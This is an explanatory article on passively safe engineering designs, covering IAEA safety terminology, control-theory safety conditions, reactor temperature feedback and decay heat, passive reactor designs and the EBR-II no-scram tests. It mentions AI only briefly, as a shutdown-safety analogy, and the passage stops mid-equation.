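# Passively safe designs: reactors, railway signals and AI systems that stay safe when power or control is lost

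## What it means for a design to be safe without a backup

A passively safe design reaches or stays in a safe condition through physics or structure alone when it loses power, control or human attention. It doesn't need a pump to start or a person to act. Reactor designers, railway signal engineers and spacecraft planners have all used the idea, under several names. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) similarly ask whether people could switch off an AI system at any moment and leave the world in an acceptable state.

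Two valves show the difference. Both are normally open, and the safe position for both is closed. In the first, a solenoid (a coil that becomes a magnet when current flows) holds the valve open against a spring. If the current stops, the spring closes the valve. The US Department of Energy calls this type "fail closed" in a 1993 training handbook. In the second, an electric motor moves the valve through gears. If the current stops, the valve stays where it was, which engineers call failing as-is, and somebody has to restore the power or turn a handwheel to close it.

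American regulators accept the second kind on pipes that pass through a reactor's containment, the leak-tight structure around it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan 6.2.4 Containment Isolation System* (2007), which guides staff reviewing a plant, calls for automatic isolation valves to take the position of greatest safety when they lose power. But it allows that a motor-operated valve will stay where it is, possibly open, and relies on redundant barriers, so sealing the line then depends on a second device working.

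### Inherent, passive, active, fail-safe

Most of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By the late 1980s the nuclear industry widely used "passive" and "inherently safe", usually without defining them and sometimes in conflicting senses. Specialists met in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 to clarify the terms, and after two more rounds of drafting the IAEA published *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* in 1991. The drafters applied a "sanity test" to each definition: nobody should be able to use it to call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe on the information available before the accidents.

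The IAEA calls a safety characteristic inherent when the choice of materials or basic design eliminates a specific hazard. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. The IAEA treats this safety as absolute rather than probabilistic, which makes the term very narrow. A power reactor contains radioactive fission products that give off decay heat, its power can potentially increase out of control, and it stores energy as heat, pressure and reactive chemicals. Eliminating all of these hazards appears impossible at any practical size, so the IAEA advises against calling a whole plant "inherently safe" without qualification.

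Where a hazard remains, engineers add passive or active systems to control it. A passive system needs no outside power, signal or force once its action has begun. It relies on natural laws, the properties of materials and energy stored inside it. Any other system is active. The IAEA first tried a simpler test, "no moving parts". But a rupture disc, a plate that bursts at a set pressure, has to move to work, and everyone in the drafting group agreed that it was passive. Some members hesitated to apply the term to check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, mainly because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The IAEA settled on outside inputs as the test because passive and active components can both be reliable or unreliable, depending on how well people design, build and maintain them.

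A passive device avoids only the failures caused by a lack of power or a failure to act. It can still break or deform, and a person can sabotage it, so being passive does not make it dependable.

The definition of fail-safe is stricter than everyday use. A component is fail-safe with respect to a given failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition, without relying on a redundant system. The spring valve is therefore fail-safe against loss of current, though not against a broken spring. The motor valve is not fail-safe against loss of current, even if the second barrier works every time. The distinction matters even though the pipe ends up shut either way, because the two safety claims need different evidence. Knowing about the spring is enough for the spring valve, but the claim for the motor valve depends on the other barrier, what operates it, and whether the event that cut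 the first power supply also cut the other one.

### The debt to chemical plants

The IAEA's strict sense of "inherent" owes much to Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer. The drafters credited his booklet *Cheaper, Safer Plants* and recommended it to readers, but noted that it never explicitly defines inherent safety. They also noted that nuclear engineers had used the concept in the same way as early as 1961, in a safety evaluation of the nuclear ship *Savannah*.

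Kletz wrote about the habit of accepting a hazard and then adding protective equipment. In 1974 a vapour cloud exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, after a leak from a plant that processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The principal cause was a badly engineered bypass, but Murphy and Ackroyd point out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the release would have done much less damage if the plant had held less flammable material, or had held it below its normal boiling point. Kletz summed up the argument in the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The approach was first called "intrinsically safer". Dennis Hendershot explains in an article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) that "inherently" replaced "intrinsically" because "intrinsically safe" already described certain electrical equipment.

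*Inherently Safer Plants*, by Kletz, uses fire protection to distinguish passive from inherent safety. A water spray is active, since someone or something has to turn it on and the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to replace it. The inherently safer choice is a material that does not burn. Kletz also described a new plant that copied an older one exactly, except that its floors were ten feet apart instead of eight. The extra height was just enough to stop a fluid that had circulated by convection in the original. Only efficiency suffered in that case, but a builder can easily remove a passive effect without changing anything that looks like a safety system.

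Chemical engineers define "passive" slightly differently. Hendershot's article sorts safety measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural, and the passive ones work "without the active functioning of any device". By that definition, a spring-loaded relief valve, which the IAEA lists as passive, would probably not qualify. Hendershot thinks the label does not matter if the design is appropriate. That seems right for an engineer choosing equipment, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has only the label to go on.

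### What a change of state requires, and the four categories

A wall protects by standing there. Most safety systems have to change from a normal state to a safe one, and the IAEA lists three things such a change requires:

- a signal, or a change in some physical quantity, that starts the action
- a motive force that moves the system to its new state
- a means of continuing to operate in that state

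A system is passive when it provides its own trigger to act, the force to move, and the means to stay in its safe position. In the spring valve, losing the current releases the compressed spring, which pushes the valve shut and keeps it there. The motor valve can hold its position once it has moved, but it needs a command and current from outside to get there.

Systems meet the requirements to different degrees, so the IAEA set out four categories of passivity.

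| Category | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No outside signal or power, no moving fluid, no moving parts | The cladding that seals nuclear fuel |
| B | Moving fluid, driven only by the heat and pressure conditions of the moment | Water circulating naturally through a heat exchanger that sits in a pool |
| C | Moving mechanical parts as well | A tank of emergency water that discharges through a check valve |
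| D | An outside signal to start the process | Battery-powered valves that open and let gravity feed water to the core |

Category D, which the IAEA labels "passive execution/active initiation", is a compromise. The energy to start the system must come from a store, such as a battery, compressed gas or water held at a height, and never from continuously generated power. The starting valves must be single-action, and manual initiation is not allowed. Even with these limits, a cooling system can be called passive but need a charged battery and a working trip circuit to start.

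The letters do not rank systems from best to worst, since a category D system may be preferable to a category B system that does the same job. The IAEA also acknowledges that active systems allow much more precise control, which operators may badly want during an accident.

The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, revisits some of this language. It still cites the 1991 document as the most common reference for the four categories, but its own definition of a passive system covers systems that are "automatically or manually initiated". A system that starts only when an operator presses a button could therefore be passive under the 2023 definition and fail the 1991 conditions. This difference matters little in a power cut, but it is critical when nobody is at the controls. The 2023 publication states that safety terms are not its focus, so the stricter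 1991 test remains the better one for claims about unattended plants.

### Grace periods instead of "walkaway safe"

Some designers described their plants as "walkaway safe". In 1991 the IAEA advised against using the phrase because it could unintentionally suggest that staff may leave after an accident. The agency recommended stating a grace period instead, which is the time for which a safety function is ensured without any action by staff.

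A grace period is meaningful only for a specified set of accidents and a specified limit on the radiation dose that the plant may cause outside its boundary during that period. Both depend on the design, the site and the country's licensing rules. Grace periods of three days for one plant and seven for another may therefore reflect different assumptions as much as different hardware. The 2023 terminology keeps the definition almost word for word and still rejects the term "walk away", even for a plant that would rely on passive systems indefinitely and need no operator action.

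### The condition in symbols

Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, gives the general idea an exact form. Let *x* be the state of a system, for instance its position and speed, and let *u* be the input from its motors, brakes or thrusters. A standard model is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

The term *f* is what the system does by itself, and *g·u* is what the actuators add. The spring in the first valve is part of *f*, and the motor in the second is part of *u*. Let *S* be the set of safe states.

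A state is passively safe if the system, starting there with zero input (*u* = 0), stays inside *S* for all later time. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a tutorial on safety proofs in robotics, states the same condition for whole sets. A system is passively safe with respect to a set if, with zero input, it never leaves that set once inside.

A backup maneuver satisfies a weaker condition, which is only that some input within the actuators' limits keeps the system in *S*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the largest set of states from which such an input exists the "viability kernel". Being in that set means only that the actuators could keep the system in *S*, so safety also requires that they do so in time.

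Kim works through a body moving toward a wall. Let *p* be its distance from the wall, *v* its velocity (negative when it approaches) and *u*<sub>max</sub> the strongest braking available. With no input the body coasts, so any approaching state ends in a collision, however slow the approach. With full braking the body stops in time if

p ≥ v² / (2·u<sub>max</sub>)

Suppose a body is 10 metres from a wall and approaching it at 4 metres per second, with brakes that can decelerate it at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 8 metres to stop, so it has a backup maneuver. If the brakes fail, it hits the wall after 2.5 seconds. If they respond half a second late, it travels 2 metres before it starts to slow, which uses up the whole margin.

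A safety proof can easily hide this dependence. Kim complains that many published guarantees assume a controller that keeps the system safe and then conclude that the system is safe. Demonstrations can mislead in the same way. In Kim's simulations, a crude rule that checked for collisions only a step or two ahead produced no collisions in 100 trials with a model robot that stops instantly when its input is zero. With a model that has inertia, the same kind of rule led to collisions in 87 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the speed limit. The first result was due to the physics of the model and was almost no evidence of how good the controller was.

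Many real designs combine the two conditions. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) counts an abort maneuver as safe if it avoids collision on the way and ends in a set of safe states that the spacecraft will not leave afterwards. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) likewise defines a simpler "backup set" inside the full safe set, because the full set is hard to compute for complex systems.

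### Which loss, which hazard, how long

In the IAEA's definitions, "fail-safe" refers to a stated failure, "inherent characteristic" to a specified hazard, and "grace period" to a length of time. The mathematical condition specifies the same three things through the choice of input, the choice of *S* and the words "for all later time". Readers can therefore ask which failure a claim of passive safety covers, which hazard it covers and how long it holds.

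Whether a design is passively safe depends on what is lost. Zero input is a fair model of a motor without current but a poor model of a thruster jammed at full power, so Kim's theorem requires that zero be among the inputs the system can actually receive. It also matters where in the machine the input goes to zero. Robotics researchers often model an arm as holding still when it gets no command, which makes it passively safe under that model. But the model relies on a fast controller to track the commanded speed. If that controller also loses power, the model must include gravity again.

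Whether a design is safe depends on which hazard is considered. A valve that springs shut prevents a leak, but shut may be the wrong position on a pipe that carries emergency cooling water, so the NRC lets isolation valves in safety systems stay open after an accident. A railway signal that defaults to stop protects against collision but not against every danger to a stationary train. According to the AIChE article, a change to a chemical plant that reduces one hazard will affect others and may introduce new ones.

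The mathematical condition requires a system to stay safe for all future time, which few physical systems can do. A pool that absorbs a reactor's decay heat does so only until the water has boiled away. Such a system should be described as safe until time *T*, where *T* is the grace period. Safety can also end because the surroundings change. Kim notes that a robot that stands still at zero input is safe among fixed obstacles, but once the obstacles move, their motion acts like a drift that the robot cannot control. Standing still is then safe only until an obstacle reaches the robot.

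## What reactor physics predicts when pumps and power are lost

When a reactor loses its pumps and power, it must stop fission and remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing afterwards. In most modern designs, physical effects alone do much to stop fission. Whether they can also remove the heat depends largely on the reactor's size and power density.

Stopping the chain reaction in a water reactor does not remove the need to cool the core. The worst pipe failure that designers plan for is a clean break in the largest coolant pipe, which empties the core of water in under 20 seconds. Buongiorno, in *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), points out that the chain reaction then stops even if no control rod moves. The core would still melt unless it was refilled with water. Every American plant of that time relied on pumps to do this, and the pumps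 ran on diesel generators if the grid was down.

### How a hot core stops its own fission

Each fission releases two or three neutrons, and power holds steady when exactly one of them causes another fission. Engineers measure departures from that balance as reactivity. If 100,000 neutrons in one generation lead to 99,990 in the next, reactivity is about −10 pcm (hundred-thousandths), and power falls. A reactor has negative temperature feedback if heating it lowers its reactivity.

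Most of this feedback usually comes from the fuel. Reactor fuel is mainly uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, called resonances, and weakly in between. Neutrons pass through these energies as they slow down after a fission. In hot fuel the uranium nuclei vibrate faster, so a neutron with slightly the wrong energy may meet a nucleus whose motion makes up the difference. This makes the resonance wider and lower. The lower peak makes little difference because the fuel still absorbs nearly every neutron at the centre, but the widening catches neutrons that would otherwise have got through, so fewer are left to cause fission. This effect, called Doppler broadening, acts as fast as the fuel heats up.

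Thermal expansion usually helps too. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Where the moderator is water, heating makes it less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons. A sodium-cooled reactor runs on fast neutrons and has no moderator, but its fuel and steel structure expand as they heat, and more neutrons leak out of the slightly larger core. The IAEA's strictest category of passivity, category A, bans moving parts but allows unavoidable changes of shape such as thermal expansion.

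*Modeling The DLOFC Accident Scenario of HTR-PM Equilibrium Core Using NEAMS Tools* (Jaradat, Schunert and Ortensi, 2023) calculates the temperature feedback for the HTR-PM, a helium-cooled Chinese reactor whose fuel comes in graphite balls called pebbles. Heating the fuel by 1 kelvin lowers reactivity by 4.3 pcm. Heating the graphite moderator by the same amount lowers it by 1.9 pcm, and heating the graphite reflector around the core raises it by 0.7 pcm, for a total of about −5.5 pcm per kelvin.

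Suppose a control rod slips out and adds 500 pcm. If the whole core heats evenly, the feedback cancels the addition once the temperature has risen by

ΔT = 500 / 5.5 ≈ 90 K

An older computer code, which Jaradat and colleagues used as a reference, gives a total of −3.8 pcm per kelvin and therefore a rise of about 130 K. The two codes agree almost exactly on the fuel's contribution but differ on the graphite's, which leaves the size of the effect much less certain than its direction.

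General Atomics, an American company, took this idea furthest in the TRIGA, a small research reactor that first ran in 1958. TRIGA fuel combines uranium with zirconium hydride. Much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is therefore inside the fuel and heats up with it. Neutrons normally lose energy to hydrogen, but in hot hydride the hydrogen atoms vibrate hard enough to give some back. The faster neutrons are less likely to cause fission and more likely to escape from the fuel. This feedback is immediate, whereas feedback from the moderator in an ordinary water reactor is delayed until heat travels from the fuel to the water. Operators demonstrate the effect by shooting a control rod out of the core with compressed air. Power jumps to hundreds of megawatts or more for a few hundredths of a second, then collapses before any mechanism could push the rod back in.

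In a core with negative feedback, heating removes reactivity and cooling adds it, so a rush of cold water can raise the power. Buongiorno's lecture treats overcooling as a separate class of accident. For the same reason, a core that has shut itself down by getting hot may start up again at low power when it cools. A lasting shutdown needs a neutron absorber, such as control rods or boron.

In some reactors, feedback raises reactivity instead of lowering it. The IAEA's *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) describes a class of reactors, including those at Chernobyl, with water as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. The water in these reactors mostly absorbs neutrons. When it boils away, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons, so reactivity rises.

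### The heat that no control rod can stop

When a uranium nucleus splits, its fragments have too many neutrons to be stable. They decay step by step, after delays that range from fractions of a second to many years, and each step releases heat. About 800 fission products contribute to this heat, according to Yoshida's *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* (2021). Those already present keep decaying after the chain reaction stops. At the moment of shutdown they supply 6 to 7 per cent of the reactor's power, or 180 to 210 megawatts for a 3,000-megawatt reactor, according to *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026). These figures, and all reactor powers below unless marked otherwise, are in megawatts of heat, which is roughly three times the electrical output.

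The heat from a single burst of fission fades roughly as *t*<sup>−1.2</sup>. Adding up the bursts over a reactor's whole period of operation gives an approximation that textbooks name after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t<sup>−0.2</sup> − (t + T)<sup>−0.2</sup>]

Here *P*₀ is the power before shutdown, *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term gives the decay heat of a reactor that had always been running before shutdown. The second subtracts the heat from fissions that would have happened before the real reactor started.

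A reactor of 1,380 megawatts, the size of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, has *T* ≈ 31.5 million seconds after a year of steady operation. One hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600 and the bracketed term is 0.194 − 0.032 = 0.163. Multiplying by 0.0622 gives 1.0 per cent of full power, or 14 megawatts. Boiling a kilogram of water already at 100 °C takes 2.26 megajoules, so 14 megawatts boils about 22 tonnes an hour.

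| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 35 MW | 56 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 14 MW | 22 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 6 MW | 10 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 3.3 MW | 5 tonnes |

The decay heat drops quickly at first and then slowly. Between the first hour and the end of the first day, it falls by only a little more than half. Over the first three days, this reactor's heat would boil away about 700 tonnes of water.

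The formula works well in the period that matters most. For a reactor that has run for two years, Yoshida gives 6.5 per cent at shutdown and 0.65 per cent after 8 hours, when the formula gives 0.63 per cent. Researchers at Hokkaido University (2025) compared a similar formula with a calculation that tracked 1,300 fission products and 21 heavier nuclides, and found good agreement.

The formula is less accurate at the shortest and longest times after shutdown. At *t* = 0 it gives infinity. According to *Improving Fission-product Decay Data for Reactor Applications* (2022), some fission continues for roughly the first 200 seconds because certain fission products release neutrons late. A reactor's true output at one minute is therefore higher than the table's 2.5 per cent. After more than a few days, the formula overestimates the heat by up to a factor of two, according to Argonne National Laboratory's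 *Thermal Decay Heat*. Argonne staff also doubt the formula's attribution, because they did not find it in either of the papers that a standard handbook cites for it.

Way and Wigner's method is too rough for present-day safety standards, according to *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020), so analysts now add up the decays of the individual nuclides. Yoshida reports that this calculation was still about 10 per cent too low for fuel from the Japanese reactor Joyo, measured between 24 and 258 days after use. American licensing rules have allowed for such errors. Buongiorno's lecture lists a 20 per cent addition to the standard decay heat curve among the assumptions required for a large pipe break.

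### Why size and power density decide the rest

A core with no pumps can lose heat through its surface, but it produces heat throughout its volume. If designers double every dimension and keep the power per cubic metre the same, the core produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface area, so each square metre has to pass twice as much heat.

The centre of the core suffers more than the edge. For a long cylinder of radius *R* that produces heat *q* per cubic metre and has thermal conductivity *k*, the steady temperature difference between centre and edge is

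ΔT = qR² / 4k

So the temperature difference grows with power density and with the square of the radius. Designers who want conduction alone to remove the heat have to keep both power density and radius small.

Each of the HTR-PM's two reactors produces 250 megawatts in a bed of pebbles 3 metres across and 11 metres high, a power density of about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre. An exercise in Sarkawi's *Reactor Heat Generation* (2022) describes a small pressurized-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, that produces 485 megawatts in a core about 1.9 metres across and 2.3 metres high. Its power density is 72 megawatts per cubic metre, about 22 times that of the HTR-PM. Large pressurized-water reactors run at around 100 megawatts per cubic metre.

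Twenty hours after shutdown, decay heat in both cores is about 0.47 per cent of full power. If, for illustration, each core conducts heat at 20 watts per metre per kelvin, a plausible figure for a very hot pebble bed and a generous one for a stack of dry fuel rods, the centre of the pebble bed would have to be about 420 K hotter than its edge to carry this heat out. In the water reactor's core the difference would have to be about 3,900 K, and uranium dioxide melts long before that. No passive cooling outside the vessel would help, because the heat could not get out of the core fast enough, so a core like that needs water among its rods.

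A pebble bed with twice the radius would fail for the same reason, because its centre would be about 1,700 K hotter than its edge. Some designers of gas-cooled reactors have partly solved this by making the core a ring around unfuelled graphite. This shortens the path the heat has to take, but no such change removes the limit on size.

A TRIGA is much easier to cool after shutdown because it is small. Many TRIGAs run at a megawatt or less, so an hour after shutdown, even one that had run continuously for a year would give off only about 10 kilowatts, the output of a few electric kettles. The reactor sits in an open pool, and the water carries the heat away by convection. The TRIGA's famous fuel stops the chain reaction but doesn't remove this remaining heat.

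Heat that reaches the edge of the HTR-PM's core passes through the graphite reflector and the steel vessel, then crosses a gap to water-cooled panels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature* that radiation carries more than 80 per cent of the heat across the gap. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the vessel sheds heat much faster as it gets hotter. The water in the panels rises to an air cooler in a tower, gives up its heat and sinks back, all without a pump.

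This system is built to remove 1.2 megawatts of heat from each reactor, about what the formula gives for a 250-megawatt reactor after 20 hours. Jaradat and colleagues simulated a complete loss of helium and found that the fuel reached its highest temperature at about the same time. The times roughly match because the core stops heating up when it produces no more heat than its surroundings can take away. The match is not exact because the hottest fuel and the vessel wall reach their peak temperatures at different times.

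### What each design still needs

The IAEA gives its letters of passivity to systems and did not apply them to named plants. Measured against its definitions, the systems that remove decay heat in the main passive designs come out roughly like this:

| Design | Category | What still has to work or last |
|---|---|---|
| PIUS | B | The pool, for about a week |
| Modular gas-cooled reactor | A inside the vessel, often B outside | Intact graphite and vessel, and outside cooling that has neither frozen nor boiled |
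| Metal-fuelled sodium reactor | B, or C to D if air dampers must open | Sodium that stays away from air and water |
| NuScale | C to D | Valves that open when they lose current, and a pool |
| AP1000 | D | Valves, some of which need battery power, and more water after 72 hours |

**PIUS** (Process Inherent Ultimate Safety) is a reactor that the Swedish company ASEA-Atom, later ABB Atom, designed around 1980, but nobody has built one. The core sits near the bottom of a huge pool of cold water containing boron, and open passages above and below connect the reactor's cooling circuit to the pool. During normal operation, the pressure from the pumps balances the difference in weight between the hot water in the circuit and the cold water in the pool, so the water in the two hardly mixes. If the pumps stop, this balance fails and pool water flows into the core without any valve having to open.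 The boron stops fission, and natural circulation then removes the decay heat. However, a minor pump fault can also flood the core with borated water and shut the plant down. T. J. Pedersen of ABB Atom chaired the meetings that produced the IAEA's definitions, and one of the examples for category B describes the principle of PIUS without naming it.

**Modular gas-cooled reactors** depend more on their fuel because they let it get hot. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article by Germany's reactor safety organisation, GRS, describes the HTR-PM's fuel. Each particle is about a millimetre across and has a core of uranium dioxide. The core is surrounded by porous carbon, which leaves room for gas, and then by layers of dense carbon, silicon carbide and dense carbon. A pebble 6 centimetres wide holds 10,000 to 20,000 of these particles. Designers generally aim to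 keep the fuel below about 1,600 °C, where the coatings still retain nearly all the fission products. In a water reactor, the legal limit for the metal cladding during a large pipe break is 1,204 °C, according to Buongiorno's lecture. Above that, the cladding can react with steam in a runaway reaction that releases more heat and hydrogen.

The particles also serve much of the function of a containment building, since the HTR-PM has no pressure-tight one. GRS considers a core meltdown physically impossible in this type of reactor but rejects the label "inherently safe". Air that enters through two leaks at once could burn or corrode the graphite. Water from the steam generator, which runs at higher pressure than the helium, could corrode the graphite and raise the reactivity.

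Gas-cooled reactors differ in how passively they remove heat outside the vessel. The American MHTGR design uses air that circulates by itself, while Japan's test reactor HTTR pumps water to a cooling tower. The HTR-PM needs no pump, but Xu and colleagues found that the water in its panels could freeze in winter and crack the pipes. Operators may then have to take one or all of the three cooling circuits out of service, although the design needs two to remove its full 1.2 megawatts.

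**Metal-fuelled sodium reactors** rely on their coolant for passive safety because they cannot rely on a low power density. *Cross-disciplinary Reactor-to-Repository Framework for Evaluating Spent Nuclear Fuel from Advanced Reactors* (2024) lists a small one at 68.8 megawatts per cubic metre, almost the power density of Sarkawi's water reactor. Sodium conducts heat very well and boils at about 880 °C at ordinary pressure, so a large pool of it can absorb a lot of heat and circulate to air coolers without pumps.

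The metal fuel helps stop fission. When power drops, fuel cools toward the temperature of the coolant, and the Doppler effect adds back some reactivity. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and normally runs far hotter than its coolant, so it adds back a lot. The metal fuel in the 2024 example averages only 155 K hotter than the sodium, so a modest rise in the sodium's temperature, and the expansion that follows, is enough to bring the power down. Operators of the American reactor EBR-II tested this in 1986. The drawback is that hot sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.

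**Passive water reactors** keep the familiar fuel and replace pumps with gravity, stored water and valves. NuScale's are the smaller ones, at 250 megawatts per module in the current version. Steam from the module rises to condensers in a surrounding pool, turns back to water and drains down again. *Technical Overview of Recent Developments in Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports that the design needs no operator action for at least 72 hours in the accidents it has to withstand. A separate set of emergency valves connects the reactor vessel to the containment around it and keeps water above the core. These valves open when their current stops, as it does in a blackout, but if a pipe leaks while the power is on, the protection system has to cut the current.

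Westinghouse's AP1000 is far larger, at 3,400 megawatts. If it loses power with its pipes intact, valves open by themselves, and water circulates through a heat exchanger in a tank inside the containment. If there is a leak, batteries have to fire explosive charges to open some of the valves, and gravity then feeds water to the core. In either case, the steel containment has to pass the heat to the outside, and water from a tank on the roof runs down over the steel to cool it. By the Way-Wigner formula, the reactor gives off enough heat in 72 hours to boil about 1,700 tonnes of water, compared with about 130 tonnes for a NuScale module. The roof tank holds enough water for those 72 hours, after which someone has to refill it.

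### The 1980s case, and what it would cost

The argument for building such reactors developed after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Irving Spiewak set it out in *Inherently Safe Reactors and a Second Nuclear Era* (1984). They called a reactor inherently safe if its safety depended on the laws of physics and chemistry rather than on intervention by people or electromechanical devices. Their two examples were PIUS and the small modular gas-cooled reactor. They thought existing reactors were about as safe as hydroelectric dams, but that the public might not accept a second wave of construction without better designs.

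If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of melting its core, a fleet of 100 will average one meltdown a century, and a fleet of 1,000 will average one a decade.

Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT, made a related case for small gas-cooled reactors in *The Reactor of the Future?* (1984). He thought the safety of large water reactors rested on probability calculations that outsiders could not check. Engineers could demonstrate a small reactor's safety in public by building one at full size and cutting off its cooling, a test nobody would risk on a large water reactor.

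Such a test covers only the accident its operators stage, so cutting off the pumps doesn't show what would happen if air or water got into the graphite. Weinberg and Spiewak also use "inherently safe" more loosely than the IAEA does, since both of their examples still produce decay heat.

The main objection was cost. By a common engineering rule of thumb, a plant's cost grows with roughly the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a 250-megawatt reactor would cost about 2.8 times as much per megawatt as a 3,400-megawatt one. Low power density raises the cost further because it requires a larger vessel for the same output. The HTR-PM's pressure vessel is 6 metres across for 250 megawatts, while the AP1000's is about 4 metres across for 3,400 megawatts.

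Manufacturers have made their passive reactors more powerful to spread the cost over more electricity, but this also increases the decay heat that passive cooling must remove. Westinghouse won American certification for its AP600 in 1999, but judged that the plant was too small to compete and enlarged it into the AP1000. NuScale raised the power of its module from 160 to 250 megawatts.

Supporters of small reactors reply that factories can build them in series and that passive plants need less equipment. In 1991, the IAEA also expected simpler designs to cost less to build and run. Results so far have been discouraging for both small and large reactors. The HTR-PM took about eleven years to build. NuScale and a group of utilities in the western United States cancelled their first plant in 2023, after the expected price of its power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The two AP1000s at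 Vogtle in Georgia had the advantages of scale but cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

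## What deliberate power-loss tests on reactors have shown

Engineers have deliberately cut off the cooling of working reactors several times to see whether they would settle into a safe state by themselves. The fullest record comes from EBR-II (Experimental Breeder Reactor II), a small sodium-cooled reactor that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho. The best-known recent tests took place in 2023 at the HTR-PM, the Chinese pebble-bed plant.

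EBR-II produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core, two main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a tank that held some 340 cubic metres of sodium. The pumps pushed sodium through the core, and the hot sodium then heated a second sodium loop, which carried the heat to the steam plant. Operators could therefore take away the cooling by stopping the main pumps, which engineers call a loss of flow, or by stopping the second loop, which they call a loss of heat sink. The protection system would normally scram the reactor after a loss of flow, and the experimenters wanted to know what would happen if it didn't.

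### Nineteen tests without a scram

*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes a programme of tests that grew more severe in small steps. Between 1984 and 1986 the staff first ran 19 tests of natural circulation, including one in which they shut off all the pumps at full power but let the control rods drop. They then raised and lowered the flow by 30 per cent, and varied the temperature of the sodium entering the core, to measure how strongly the power responded. They used these measurements in a computer model of the plant.

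Only then did the staff begin 19 further tests in which the pumps slowed to a stop and the rods stayed where they were. The first six, in May 1985, started at a sixth of full power. After each test the team compared the measured temperatures with the predicted ones before going on to the next. Seven of the tests show the pattern:

| Test | Starting power | Time for main pumps to stop | Auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
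|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 16.7% | 85 s | on | 618 °C |
| 31 | 16.7% | 19 s | on | 657 °C |
| 37 | 100% | 600 s | off | 604 °C |
| 39 | 100% | 300 s | off | 672 °C |
| 43 | 70% | 95 s | on battery | 713 °C |
| 44 | 90% | 95 s | on battery | 774 °C |
| 45 | 100% | 95 s | on battery | 802 °C |

The temperatures are for the hottest fuel pin and include an allowance for uncertainty, so the real peaks should have been lower.

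When the pumps slow down, the core at first makes as much heat as before, but less sodium passes through to collect it. The sodium comes out hotter, the core expands, more neutrons leak away and the power falls. If the pumps stop quickly, the temperature shoots up before the power has had time to follow. If they stop slowly, power and flow fall almost together. That is why test 31, at a sixth of full power, had a higher predicted peak than test 37 at full power. (Test 31 also began with only 19 per cent of the normal flow, so each kilogram of sodium was already carrying nearly its usual load of heat.)

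Test 45, on 3 April 1986, simulated a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power. The operators bypassed the usual loss-of-flow scrams and cut the electricity to the main pumps and the second loop's pump. Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* that the core temperatures rose substantially, peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell to much lower values. Fission died away toward zero without any rod moving, and the reactor suffered no damage. Planchon and colleagues give the starting conditions as 100 per cent power and a 95-second coastdown in one place, and as 95 per cent and 100 seconds in another, probably because the two numbers were swapped in one of them.

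The predicted 802 °C was well above the plant's usual limit of 715 °C for disturbances expected during a reactor's life, so the team had to show that the fuel could survive a short time at higher temperatures. They heated fuel in furnaces to measure how long the cladding lasted, then ran an assembly hot in the reactor until it failed. The failure released some fission gas but had no worse effect. The new limits took account of time as well as temperature, and test 45 stayed within them. This approach was sound, but it means that EBR-II's response to a blackout without a scram was acceptable only under limits that the experimenters had developed for the occasion.

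Test 39 stayed under the usual limit, at 672 °C, because its pumps took 300 seconds to stop. EBR-II's pumps could not coast that long after a real power cut. In the test, an electronic controller slowed them along a set curve to imitate the heavier pumps and motors a new plant might have. The result is therefore good evidence about how such a plant would behave, but weaker evidence about EBR-II itself.

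### Why the core did not stay hot

Chang and colleagues give an equation that shows where the temperature should end up. For slow changes, the change in reactivity is

δρ = A·δP + B·δ(P/F) + C·δT

Here *P* is the power and *F* the flow, both as fractions of their full values, and *T* is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. *A*, *B* and *C* are negative numbers that engineers measure in the reactor. If no rod moves and the reactor settles at a new steady power, δρ must be zero. Starting from full power and full flow, with *T* unchanged, this gives

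P/F = 1 + (A/B)(1 − P)

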